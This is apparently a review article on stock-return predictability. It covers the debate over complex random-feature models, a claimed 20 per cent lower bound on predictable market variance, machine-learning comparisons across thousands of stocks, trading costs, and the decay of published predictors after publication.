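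Kelly and Malamud also distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity, so neither side believes that the model has 12,000 free parameters. But then the title of the original paper overstates the case. If adding features beyond the number of months mainly shrinks the slopes, a researcher could get much of the same benefit from a smaller model with a suitable ridge penalty, or from the kernel formula.

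### What survives

None of these critics found an error in the proof that, under its assumptions, large models can beat small ones when the signal is spread over many features. Nagel says there is still good reason to expect models with many predictors and proper shrinkage to outperform small models that leave out relevant predictors. Kelly warns that the result does not justify adding arbitrary predictors, and recommends including every plausibly relevant one.

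The claim that the model learned to time the market from 12 months of data looks untenable. Whatever explains the strategy's gains, Nagel finds that almost all of them came before the 1970s. In the replication by Guo and colleagues, the original method without a penalty had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 from 1975 to 2020, compared with 0.56 for the market, and the method's alpha had a t-statistic of 1.25. The Sharpe ratio of the simple 12-month average also fell, from 0.52 before 1975 to 0.35 after.

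Longer training windows give the complex model a better chance to learn. With 120 months and a small penalty, Guo and colleagues found an alpha over the full sample that was significant at the 5 per cent level, even after controlling for the historical average. But an investor would have had to know in advance to choose a small penalty. When the penalty was chosen using past data, the alpha's t-statistic was 1.90, and about a quarter of the runs with scrambled features had a higher one.

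*The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reports that performance also rises with complexity in every other asset class it covers, including bonds, commodities and currencies. This makes it less likely that the result in US stocks was a fluke, but it doesn't answer Nagel's objection, because some of these models also trained on fewer than 20 observations. Any ridgeless regression on so short a window forecasts with a weighted average of recent returns, so it would profit wherever momentum did.

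Both sides now emphasise how little can be learned from a short sample. In 2025, Hasan Fallahgoul derived formal bounds implying that nobody could learn a complex relation from samples this small. Kelly and Malamud also stress the limits to learning, but Chen and colleagues use those limits to argue that returns may be far more predictable than any model's out-of-sample R² suggests.

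## The claim that market returns are at least 20 per cent predictable

Stock market forecasts may perform poorly because there is little signal to find, or because estimation error hides a real signal. In December 2025, Chen, Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud argued for the second explanation. They calculated that published economic variables could in principle explain at least 20 per cent of the variance of monthly US market returns, although the best forecasts explain only 1 to 2 per cent. Kelly and Malamud also wrote the paper on 12,000 random features. Kelly works for AQR, and Malamud consults for the firm.

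### From a bad forecast to a lower bound

Let $f_t$ be the return that an ideal forecaster would expect next month, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise around it. The average squared error of a real forecast $\hat f_t$ on new data is

$$\sigma^2 + E\left[(f_t - \hat f_t)^2\right]$$

The second term, the estimation error, is unobservable because $f_t$ is unknown, but part of it can be calculated from the features alone. As in Nagel's formula for the random-feature model, a ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns, with weights that depend only on the features. The forecast therefore includes a weighted sum of the noise in those returns. If the noise is independent from month to month, has constant variance and is unrelated to the features, the variance of that sum is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights.

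Chen and colleagues square the weights a forecast puts on past returns, add them up, and average the total over the test months. They call the result the limits-to-learning gap, $L$. A forecast that averages 100 past returns gives each a weight of 0.01, so $L$ is $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$. A forecast that repeats one past return has an $L$ of 1, and its squared error is at least twice the variance of the noise.

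The forecast may also get the signal part wrong, but on average that can only add to the error. The squared error is therefore at least $\sigma^2(1+L)$. Dividing by the average squared return gives $1 - R^2_{OOS} \ge (1+L)(1-R^2_*)$, where $R^2_*$ is the score of the ideal forecaster and the benchmark is a forecast of zero. Rearranged, this is

$$R^2_* \ge \frac{R^2_{OOS} + L}{1 + L}$$

In an invented example, a model has an $L$ of 0.375 and an out-of-sample R² of −10 per cent. If returns were pure noise, the R² should have been about −37.5 per cent. The model did better than that, so its training returns must have contained some signal, and the formula gives (−0.10 + 0.375)/1.375 = 20 per cent.

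### Results for returns, ratios and interest rates

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 14 monthly series from the Welch and Goyal dataset, including the market's excess return. They subtracted each series' average over the previous 36 months, divided by its standard deviation over the same months, and cut off values beyond ±3. They then kept only the part that last month's value didn't predict. They generated up to 20,000 random features from the processed series, trained on data from 1933 to 1989, and tested on data from 1990 to 2024. They chose a weak ridge penalty because strong shrinkage makes $L$ small and the bound uninformative.

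One version of the features used the tanh function, which flattens extreme values, and the other used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The bounds in the table already allow for sampling error at 95 per cent confidence. The last column is the best R² that any of the paper's other models achieved on the test data.

| Processed series | Lower bound, tanh | Lower bound, ReLU | Best R² achieved |
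|---|---|---|---|
| Market excess return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Dividends divided by earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Treasury-bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term minus short-term interest rate | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Variance of stock returns | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The headline figure for the market comes from the ReLU version, and the tanh version gives less than half as much. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues revised the market's bounds to 6 and 20 per cent and the best R² achieved to 3 per cent.

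The Treasury-bill rate is their best example of a bound that a better model later reached. Ordinary ridge regression on random features reached 5 per cent. A second method builds sums and products of the variables, keeps those that look strongest in the training data and then runs a ridge regression. It reached 10 per cent, the same as the tanh bound, but the match is partly luck, since they picked the best of many settings by its score on the test data. In the May slides, the bounds are 13 and 7 per cent and the best model reaches 7. A forecastable bill rate is also much less surprising than a forecastable stock market, because long-term bond prices can already reflect an expected change in the rate, which leaves no easy profit.

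Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.80 between the tanh bounds and the best R² achieved across the 14 series. Without one series, dividends divided by earnings, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.3. That series involves no market prices. They say even their best model fell far short of the bound for five series, including the market return.

### A small difference between two large numbers

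Svetlana Bryzgalova, an economist who discussed the paper by Chen and colleagues at a conference in Singapore in 2026, calls the method elegant but doubts that the bounds are stable. With so many features, $L$ is typically between 1 and 3, and the out-of-sample R² between −80 and −250 per cent. The bound depends on their sum, which is small. If $L$ is 2, lowering the R² from −170 to −180 per cent reduces the bound from 10 to 6.7 per cent. Bryzgalova lists several arbitrary choices that could move the R² by this much, including the length of the rolling window, the cut-off for extreme values and the random draw of the features.

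The published bounds are also the highest found across different numbers of features, but the 95 per cent allowance assumes that one number of features was chosen in advance. This is selection bias again, though probably mild, because models with 10,000 and 15,000 features give similar forecasts.

When Chen and colleagues made the ridge penalty a hundred times stronger, the forecasts improved and the correction became negligible. The evidence for 20 per cent therefore comes entirely from a model that overfits badly but whose forecasts were somewhat less poor than expected. This doesn't refute the claim, since a lower bound near zero is compatible with any amount of predictability.

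### Where the assumptions could fail

With an $L$ of 2, a model trained on pure noise should score −200 per cent. A bound of 20 per cent means that the actual model scored −140 per cent. Either signal or a change in the amount of noise could explain the difference. If returns were unpredictable and the noise variance were 30 per cent lower in the training years than in the test years, the model would absorb less noise than the formula assumes and would also score −140 per cent. A 10 per cent difference would produce a bound of 6.7 per cent without any signal. Dividing each return by its recent volatility should remove most of this problem, but even a small remaining difference in variance would affect the bound.

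Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial targets, keeping the real features. When the target was pure noise, the formula sometimes gave a bound above zero, but the version with the sampling allowance never exceeded the true value. The same was true when the noise had calm and turbulent spells, whether or not they rescaled it first, and when they planted real signals with an R² of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. These checks are useful, but they didn't cover a lasting change in variance, because the turbulent noise had the same long-run variance in the training and test periods.

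The proof also assumes that noise in returns doesn't affect the features. In real data, a surprise fall in share prices in March raises the dividend-price ratio at the end of March, which is the link behind the bias that Stambaugh analysed. Such a link can make the lower bound far too high. Suppose a forecaster predicts that each month's return will equal last month's, so that $L$ is 1, and consecutive returns have a correlation of 0.15. The out-of-sample R² is 2 × 0.15 − 1 = −70 per cent, and the formula gives a lower bound of 15 per cent, but the true R² is 0.15², or about 2 per cent. The formula fails because last month's surprise helps to predict this month's return.

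This failure should nearly vanish in the actual test, where the model is fixed in 1989 and the old surprises are soon years out of date. But surprises during the training years still affected the training features, and so the weights, which means the squared weights may not correctly measure how much noise the forecast absorbed. Simulations like those of Welch and Goyal, in which returns are unpredictable but move the variables as real returns do, would show how large the error is.

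The processing itself adds some predictability, because it subtracts the average of the previous 36 months, which is known in advance, from each return. Even if returns were purely random, this average would account for 1/37, or 2.7 per cent, of the variance of the processed return. That is far too little to explain a bound of 20 per cent, but it is about as large as the best R² anyone achieved on the processed market return.

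### What 20 per cent would be worth

A monthly R² of 20 per cent implies an average squared Sharpe ratio of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 a month for an investor who knows $f_t$. Its square root is 0.5 a month, or about 1.7 a year. The annual ratio over a long record would be somewhat lower, around 1.4 if expected returns are normally distributed, because the investor's positions would vary in size. Holding the market earned an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, and adding the strategy with 12,000 features would have raised it to about 0.6. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an R² of 20 per cent would multiply a market timer's average excess return by about 13.

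The tanh bounds imply lower ratios, about 1.1 for the December figure and 0.9 for the May one, but even these are far above what the published variables have achieved. The ratios also apply to the processed returns. Bryzgalova counts 25 months, including October 1987 and October 2008, in which the cut-off shrank an extreme return that an investor would have experienced in full.

She also objects that the dividend-price ratio barely changes from month to month, so a bound of 33 per cent on its surprises covers only about 1 per cent of its total variance. The arithmetic is right, but the claim is much bolder than the 1 per cent figure makes it seem. Dividends hardly move in a month, so a surprise in the ratio is mostly a price change with the sign reversed, and anyone who could forecast a third of the variance of those surprises could make a great deal of money.

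Chen and colleagues accept that such large rewards would be a serious puzzle if investors knew $f_t$, but they argue that investors don't know it and can't easily learn it.

### Signals that exist but that nobody can learn

Returns can look predictable in hindsight even when investors could not have predicted them at the time. *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data* (Martin and Nagel, 2019; journal version 2022) shows this with a model of investors who have to learn how a large number of company characteristics affect future cash flows. The investors are indifferent to risk and shrink their estimates by exactly the right amount, but they still make mistakes because past cash flows contain noise. Those mistakes affect prices, so an economist who later looks back over the full history finds that the characteristics "predicted" returns. With enough characteristics, this is almost certain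 to happen. But the economist could not have profited at the time, because the investors had already made the best use of the data available then.

In this model, an investor who knew the true coefficients could make money, so the ideal R² is above zero, but the achievable R² is zero. Martin and Nagel found a similar pattern in US stocks, using each stock's returns over the previous 120 months as features. A regression on five decades of data picked up momentum and other well-known effects. Regressions on rolling 20-year windows predicted much less well out of sample, and in the most recent 15 years they predicted almost nothing.

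In *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024) study investors who look for mispriced stocks. Invented numbers show why this is hard. Suppose 150 of 3,000 stocks have an alpha of plus or minus 0.5 per cent a month, and every stock has 10 per cent of independent monthly noise. An investor who knew these alphas would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.1. But with 60 months of data, a genuine alpha has an average t-statistic of only 0.4. Buying and selling every stock in proportion to its average past return gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.2, and a cleverer rule would hardly do better because the alphas are so faint. According to Inquire Europe, an institute for quantitative investment research, Xiu compared the task to picking real coins off the ground among many fakes, with too little time to check each one.

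On US stocks from 1965 to 2020, Da and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge of the alphas would have given an average annual Sharpe ratio above 4.8. The best strategies that used only past data stayed below 0.7, before trading costs. Like the 20 per cent, the higher figure is a statistical estimate that nobody has earned, although it comes from many stocks instead of one index.

Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, calculates the sample size below which no method can learn reliably. For 12,000 features and an R² of 2 to 3 per cent, the minimum is more than 25 to 30 years of data. Kelly and colleagues used 12 months, and Fallahgoul concludes that the success of their strategy must come from something simpler. Chen and colleagues train on 57 years, which is above the minimum, but this only means that Fallahgoul's proof does not rule out learning. Nagel notes that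 even several decades of data can be little compared with the number of nonlinear combinations that a model has to consider.

Investors can't profit from a signal that nobody can learn. Their positions depend on the estimated forecast, so believing the 20 per cent bound gives them no reason to hold larger ones. The bound could affect whether researchers keep looking for a signal. In their slides, Chen and colleagues ask whether a firm should pay $2 million for a dataset after its first models have failed, and a reliable bound would help to answer that. But the bound doesn't show whether a better model would find the signal or whether learning it would take centuries of data, and no number of failed models could show that the claim is wrong.

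## Ranking thousands of stocks with 900 features

Better methods are more likely to show an advantage when tested on thousands of individual stocks than on one index. The standard example is a 2020 paper by Gu and colleagues, which compared thirteen models on the same US stocks with the same features.

### The comparison

The data cover nearly 30,000 stocks from March 1957 to December 2016, with more than 6,200 in an average month. Each stock has 94 characteristics, such as size, past returns and how heavily investors trade it. Gu and colleagues also multiplied every characteristic by each of eight economy-wide variables from the Welch and Goyal dataset, so that size, for example, could matter more when share prices are low relative to book value. The 94 characteristics, these 752 products and 74 industry indicators add up to 920 features.

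Every month they replaced each characteristic with the stock's rank among all stocks, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, which keeps extreme values from dominating the fit. They assumed that annual accounts take six months to reach investors and quarterly accounts take four. They trained the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose penalties and other settings, and tested on the last 30, starting in 1987. They refitted the models once a year, adding a year of training data each time. The scores below are monthly out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero.

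| Method | All stocks | Largest 1,000 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 920 features | −3.46% | −11.28% |
| Regression on size, book-to-market and momentum | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Partial least squares | 0.27% | −0.14% |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% |
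| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 0.36% | 0.64% |

The elastic net drops most features and shrinks the slopes on the rest. Principal components regression compresses the 920 features into a few dozen weighted averages that capture most of what they have in common, and regresses returns on those averages. Partial least squares also builds averages, but gives more weight to features that predict returns well on their own. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree splits stocks into groups with yes-or-no questions ("is it small?", "did it fall last month?") and uses each group's average return as its forecast.

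Trees and neural networks can pick up combinations of features that a linear model misses. In the three-layer network, for instance, the tendency of last month's losers to rebound was strongest among small stocks, while momentum was strongest among large ones. Combinations seem to matter more than nonlinear effects of single features, because a model that fitted a curve to each feature separately scored only 0.19 per cent.

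The neural networks' lead over simpler methods is less certain than it appears in the table. Gu and colleagues tested each pair of models for a reliable difference in squared error, using a statistic that can be read like a t-statistic. The three-layer network scored 2.13 against the three-feature regression and 1.19 against principal components regression, both below the threshold of 2.64 that applies after adjusting for the twelve comparisons. So there is overwhelming evidence that some form of regularisation beats a plain regression on 920 features, but only suggestive evidence that nonlinear models beat good linear ones.

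### How so small an R² gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.35

Each month, Gu and colleagues sorted stocks into ten equal groups by forecast, bought the top group and sold the bottom group short, weighting stocks by market value. With forecasts from the four-layer network, the top group averaged an excess return of 1.75 per cent a month and the bottom group −0.52 per cent. The long-short portfolio earned 2.26 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, for a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The same strategy with the three-feature regression had a ratio of 0.61.

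The four-layer network's R² was 0.39 per cent. Timing a single asset with that R² would give a yearly Sharpe ratio of only about 0.22. Ranking thousands of stocks does better because most of the noise cancels across the many stocks with the highest and lowest predicted returns.

An R² of 0.39 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and outcome. If the monthly return on a typical stock has a standard deviation of 15 points, the forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.94 points. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom tenth averages the same distance below, so the expected gap between the two groups is 3.5 × 0.94 ≈ 3.3 points a month. The actual gap, with stocks weighted equally, was 3.33 points.

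Each group holds about 620 stocks. If their noise were independent, the long-short portfolio would have a standard deviation of less than 1 point and a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 13. The actual equal-weighted ratio was 2.45, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, the same as for a portfolio of about 20 independent stocks on each side. The noise is not independent because the stocks that a model ranks highly in a given month resemble each other.

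The four-layer network was the best of a dozen strategies in the test period. Picking it for that reason could overstate its performance, but the effect is small here, because an investor could have done nearly as well without knowing in advance which model would win. A strategy that each year used the model that had done best on the validation data had a ratio of 1.23, and one that averaged the strategies had 1.33.

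### Keeping many weak features or picking a few

Picking out the few good features may not be the best way to handle 920 mostly useless ones. The elastic net does this, and in the table it did worse than the three-feature regression and both methods that average features together. In the first ten years of the test it usually kept fewer than five features.

Gu and colleagues explain the problem with a simple case in which every feature equals next month's return plus its own independent noise. Picking the best feature keeps all of that feature's noise, while averaging all the features cancels most of the noise.

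In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu (2025) compare ridge and lasso penalties, each used alone. Ridge shrinks every slope but drops none. The lasso penalises the absolute values of the slopes, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They study signals so weak that even the best method's proportional improvement over a zero forecast vanishes as the sample grows. In this setting, ridge with the right penalty still beats the zero forecast by a small margin. The lasso does not beat it with any penalty, and does best when it sets every slope to zero.

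For example, suppose many uncorrelated features have true slopes that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 standard errors. About 5.5 per cent of them will have an estimated t-statistic above 2 or below −2, compared with 4.6 per cent if none had any signal. So nearly all the features that pass such a filter do so by luck, and most of the signal is in the features it discards.

Forecasting zero ignores the true slopes, so its error equals their total variance. The best ridge penalty multiplies every estimate by 0.09/1.09 ≈ 0.08, which reduces that error by about 8 per cent. A lasso that drops estimates within 2 standard errors of zero, and shrinks the others toward zero by 2 standard errors, has an error about 7 per cent larger than forecasting zero. A higher threshold reduces this extra error, but only because it leaves fewer features in the model.

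In Shen and Xiu's theory, the gain or loss from ridge relative to a zero forecast is proportional to

$$\frac{a}{2\lambda^2} - \frac{b}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rescaled penalty, $a$ grows with the noise and $b$ with the strength of the signal. Negative values mean that ridge wins. The best penalty is $a/b$, and any penalty above half of that beats zero. A forecaster who shrinks too much therefore gives up some of the gain, while one who shrinks far too little does worse than with no model. With no penalty at all, the expression goes to infinity, so under weak signals the ridgeless regression loses to zero. Shen and Xiu also prove that cross-validation finds the right penalty in the limit, if the observations are independent.

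They then reran the stock exercise with data to 2021. Ridge had an R² of 0.19 per cent and the lasso 0.10 per cent. A neural network had an R² of 0.26 per cent with a ridge-type penalty and 0.14 per cent with a lasso-type penalty. Equal-weighted long-short portfolios had Sharpe ratios of 2.13 for the ridge-type network, 1.64 for ridge regression and 1.55 for the lasso-type network. On yearly returns of the whole market, with 16 features and 57 forecasts, ridge had an R² of 0.80 per cent and the lasso −12.19 per cent.

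These results don't show that returns depend on hundreds of features, because in Shen and Xiu's theory ridge can outperform the lasso even if most features are useless, as long as the useful ones are weak. Ridge has no advantage when signals are strong. For monthly growth in US industrial production, which is much easier to forecast than returns, the lasso and ridge both scored about 15 per cent.

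### Small stocks and trading costs

An equal-weighted portfolio puts as much money into a tiny company as into a giant one, and the stocks of tiny companies are expensive to trade. When Gu and colleagues excluded stocks below the 20th percentile of company size on the New York Stock Exchange, the equal-weighted portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.69.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that deep-learning strategies earn their profits in stocks whose mispricing other traders can't easily correct, and in periods when correcting it is hardest. Excluding the smallest companies, companies in financial distress, or periods of high market volatility reduces profits considerably. Reasonable trading costs reduce them further, because the strategies trade a lot and take extreme positions.

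In the table, trees and neural networks have a higher R² among the 1,000 largest stocks than among all stocks, but their forecasts can still vary more among small stocks, because R² is a share of variance and small stocks have much more variance. If the monthly standard deviation of returns is 20 points for small stocks and 9 for large ones, the three-layer network's R² of 0.45 per cent on the smallest 1,000 gives forecasts with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Its R² of 0.70 per cent on large stocks gives only 0.75 points. Large stocks also move together more, so some of their R² probably comes from forecasting the common movement, which a long-short portfolio cancels out.

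High turnover also adds to trading costs. The neural-network portfolios turned over between 110 and 130 per cent a month. On the same measure, a strategy that bets only on reversals of last month's return turned over 173 per cent, and it has to replace nearly everything it holds. The four-layer network's 127 per cent therefore implies that it replaced about 63 per cent of each side every month. If each purchase or sale costs half a per cent of its value, trading would reduce the monthly return of 2.26 per cent by about 1.3 percentage points.

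The most important features are part of the reason. Recent price movements, including last month's return, momentum over the past year and industry momentum, ranked among the strongest predictors in every model. Liquidity and volatility measures came next. Rankings based on recent price movements change quickly. A ranking by company size changes so little that a size strategy turned over only 23 per cent.

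*Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) measures trading costs with estimates of the gap between buying and selling prices. With equal weights, a strategy built on accounting features and rebalanced once a year earned 0.95 per cent a month before costs and 0.73 per cent after. One built on past returns earned 1.38 per cent a month before costs but lost 0.97 per cent after. With value weights, the past-return strategy earned 0.78 per cent a month before costs and lost 0.29 per cent after.

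The headline Sharpe ratios therefore overstate what anyone could have earned by following the forecasts exactly. Momentum and reversal signals may still be useful after costs. The models minimise forecast error without accounting for trading costs, so an investor could trade less often and keep more of the return.

### Features that nobody had found yet

The walk-forward design keeps future returns from affecting the models' slopes, but not from affecting the choice of features. Gu and colleagues took their 94 characteristics from published research, much of which appeared during or after the test period. Li and colleagues give the example of asset growth, which economists reported in 2008 as a predictor of stock returns, so an investor in 1987 had no particular reason to single it out. The models could use it from the first month of the test, and it was on the list because it had predicted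 returns, partly in the test years.

To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues generated features mechanically. They took 240 items from company accounts and applied the same 76 transformations to each, such as yearly changes and ratios to other items. Removing duplicates and meaningless combinations left 18,113 features. They fitted boosted trees to the following year's stock returns, refitted them annually, and tested them from 1987 to 2019. The table shows their equal-weighted long-short portfolios.

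| Features | Return per month | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18,113 mechanical accounting features | 0.95% | 1.02 |
| Past monthly returns, without the latest month | 1.38% | 1.04 |
| Published features used by Gu and colleagues | 3.57% | 2.35 to 2.95 |
| Larger collection of published features | 5.18% | 3.68 |

The range in the third row covers boosted trees and shallow neural networks. With value weights, the ratio for the mechanical accounting features was only 0.30, though the average return of 0.40 per cent a month was still significant (t-statistic 2.34). Among large stocks, the evidence was marginal and in some tests insignificant.

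The last two rows show that Li and colleagues' programs matched the earlier results when given the earlier features, which rules out poor machine learning as the explanation. The gains since 2020 seem to come more from the choice of features, which is where hindsight enters, than from the choice of model. Moving from the older list of published features to a larger one raised the Sharpe ratio to 3.68 with ordinary boosted trees. Li and colleagues list two more elaborate models, by other teams, with ratios of 2.6 and 2.75 on published features.

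It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from hindsight. The published features include monthly price data, while the accounting features change once a year, so the two lists differ in information as well as in hindsight. Li and colleagues tested part of the difference in information by removing last month's return from the published lists. The monthly return fell from 3.57 to 3.04 per cent on the older list and from 5.18 to 4.87 per cent on the larger one, but most of the gap remained. An investor in 1987 also knew more than a mechanical list contains, because some predictors, such as company size, had already been published.

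Their test isn't fully real-time either. They cite a boosted-tree method that Jerome Friedman published in 2001, and they ran it on a cluster of 14 computers. An investor in 1987 had neither, so even 1.02 is a generous estimate of the ratio achievable at the start of the test.

The journal version of the study, *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (2025), has the subtitle "The role of feature engineering", which describes the finding fairly. Much of the skill is knowing what to measure and in which form, and tests that start from published features already rely on that knowledge.

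### The same data, different answers

Two teams tried to repeat the 2020 exercise and got different results, though neither made an obvious mistake. Boosted trees had an R² of 0.34 per cent in the original and −0.30 per cent in Shen and Xiu's version, which runs five years longer. Random forests fell from 0.33 to 0.10 per cent. The equal-weighted long-short portfolio from Shen and Xiu's boosted trees had a Sharpe ratio of 0.80. Li and colleagues, who left out financial companies and stocks below one dollar, got at least 2.35 from boosted trees on nearly the same features and years.

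Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, provide a third version, also tested from 1987 to 2021. Like Shen and Xiu, they gave the neural networks a ridge-type penalty. They used ordinary squared error throughout and averaged three networks for each forecast. The one-layer network scored 0.33 per cent, as in the original. The three-layer network, the best forecaster in the 2020 study, fell from 0.40 to 0.16, and the four-layer network fell from 0.39 to 0.07. The elastic net rose from 0.11 to 0.30, ahead of principal components regression at 0.24, which is some evidence against the view that averaging features beats selecting them.

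These swings are as large as the differences between methods that the original study set out to measure, so a ranking of models from a single run is weak evidence. Results varied least for the simple methods, which were the three-feature regression, the two dimension-reduction methods and the one-layer network.

### Allowing for error in the forecasts

Barendse and Cheng mainly study how certain we can be about a Sharpe ratio that comes from estimated forecasts. The usual confidence interval treats the strategy's positions as fixed and accounts only for luck in the returns. But the positions come from a model that would have been different with different training data. They want to measure how useful the features are, so they try to estimate the Sharpe ratio that a trading rule would have if it used the *true* expected returns given those features.

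Their correction is easiest to see with one asset and a position equal to the forecast $m$. Let $f$ be the true expected return and $r$ the actual return. The strategy's profit is $mr$, which averages $mf$, whereas the true forecast would earn $f^2$ on average. Barendse and Cheng subtract a term that depends on the forecast error and on how strongly positions respond to forecasts. In this case it is $m(m-r)$, which leaves

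$$mr - m(m-r) = 2mr - m^2$$

On average this equals $f^2 - (m-f)^2$. Suppose the true value $f$ is 1 and the forecast $m$ is 1.2. The ordinary estimate of average profit is 1.2, 20 per cent too high, and the corrected one is 0.96, 4 per cent too low. The correction makes the estimate's error proportional to the square of the forecast's error rather than to the forecast's error itself, so it is much smaller if the forecast is already fairly good. A similar correction applies to the variance of the profit.

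Having thousands of stocks does not make forecast errors negligible, because many features are common to all stocks or move together across them. In the data, the ranks of market values had a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, for 62 per cent of pairs of stocks. Barendse and Cheng simulated the consequences with a neural network trained on 420 months and tested on 360. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level should reject the true Sharpe ratio of a market-timing strategy 5 per cent of the time. It rejected it in 7 to 11 per cent of runs with 50 stocks and in 34 to 54 per cent with 500. Adding stocks reduced the noise in the index but not the error in the forecasts, so the conventional test gave a smaller margin of error around an estimate that was still wrong. The corrected test's rejection rate stayed between 4.5 and 7.4 per cent.

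They then applied both tests to the real forecasts. None of the nine market-timing strategies significantly beat the S&P 500 or either of two broader indices, with or without the correction. Gu and colleagues had combined their stock forecasts into a forecast of the S&P 500, and reported that timing the index with the three-layer network raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.77. In Barendse and Cheng's version, the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.61, and the best timing strategy, from the one-layer network, had 0.67 after correction. The t-statistic of the difference was 0.53. All nine strategies had Sharpe ratios significantly above zero by the conventional test, but only six did by the corrected one.

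The long-short portfolios held up much better. They bought roughly the top tenth of stocks and sold the bottom tenth with equal weights, using a smoothed cut-off because the correction needs positions that change gradually with the forecast. The last column of the table shows the result of testing the corrected Sharpe ratio against that of the S&P 500.

| Method | Sharpe ratio, conventional | Sharpe ratio, corrected | t-statistic of corrected gap over the S&P 500 |
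|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature regression | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Elastic net | 1.69 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Principal components regression | 1.62 | 1.60 | 3.32 |
| Partial least squares | 1.88 | 1.82 | 4.07 |
| Neural network, one layer | 2.20 | 2.17 | 5.72 |
| Neural network, two layers | 1.47 | 1.94 | 3.68 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Neural network, four layers | 0.11 | 0.34 | −0.28 |
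| Neural network, five layers | −0.01 | −0.08 | −1.61 |

Five methods significantly beat all three indices under both tests, and for most of them the correction slightly strengthened the evidence. The correction made a large difference for the deep networks. Under the conventional test, the four-layer network did significantly worse than the S&P 500, but after correction its standard error was about 0.9, too large to tell which did better.

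The table also gives a reason to treat the corrected ratios with caution. Every method except the three-feature regression uses the same features, so their corrected ratios all estimate the same number, the Sharpe ratio of the true signal. Yet the estimate is 2.17 from the one-layer network and 0.94 from the three-layer network, each with a standard error of about 0.2. The correction works only if the forecasts are accurate enough, and these estimates are so far apart that at least one network's forecasts must not be. Barendse and Cheng's guarantee for neural networks also requires the true relation to be very smooth, with more derivatives than there are features, and nobody can check that with 920 features.

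Their result shows that the best long-short gains are not an artefact of ignoring forecast error. But the test still uses the published features, equal weights on small stocks and returns before trading costs. In Li and colleagues' work, the choice of features and weighting alone explains the gap between Sharpe ratios above 2 and one of 0.30, all before trading costs.

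## What happened to published stock-return predictors after publication

Published predictors owe part of their success to hindsight, because researchers chose them after seeing the returns they predict. Anyone can measure that part by checking how well each predictor worked after its original sample ended. The publication date also shows roughly when other investors could have read about the predictor and started to trade on it.

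### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 academic studies that rank stocks against each other. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and sold short the fifth predicted to do worst. They then compared the portfolios' returns in three periods, using data up to 2013.

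| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Drop from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The drops come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ a little from the drops in the plain averages.

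Any selection bias in a predictor's return should disappear as soon as the sample ends, before most investors can read the paper. Competition from investors trading on the predictor should mostly start with publication. McLean and Pontiff conclude that selection bias explains at most 26 per cent of the original return, and that trading by people who learned of the predictor explains at least another 32 per cent.

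Short selling gives direct evidence that investors traded on the predictors after publication. Short sellers already favoured stocks with low predicted returns, but the gap in short selling between those stocks and stocks with high predicted returns roughly tripled after publication. Returns also held up better for predictors concentrated in small, volatile or rarely traded stocks, where competing for those returns is expensive.

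The effects of bias and competition are hard to separate. Drafts circulate before journals print them, and about half of the extra short selling came before publication, so some of the 26 per cent is probably due to competition. But new buyers can push prices up at first, which would hide some of the bias. McLean and Pontiff looked for this price rise after publication among slow-moving predictors, whose portfolios change little, and found only weak signs of it.

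The 26 per cent estimate is also imprecise, because 56 months is a short time. Its standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be under 10 per cent or over 40 per cent. In the first year after the samples ended, returns were no lower than before, which is odd if luck had inflated the earlier returns.

Trading also became cheaper over the same decades, which would have helped investors compete returns away even if nobody had read the papers. But the papers came out at different times, so McLean and Pontiff could compare predictors with each other in the same month. The drops were then 31 and 53 per cent, so a general trend explains little of the decline.

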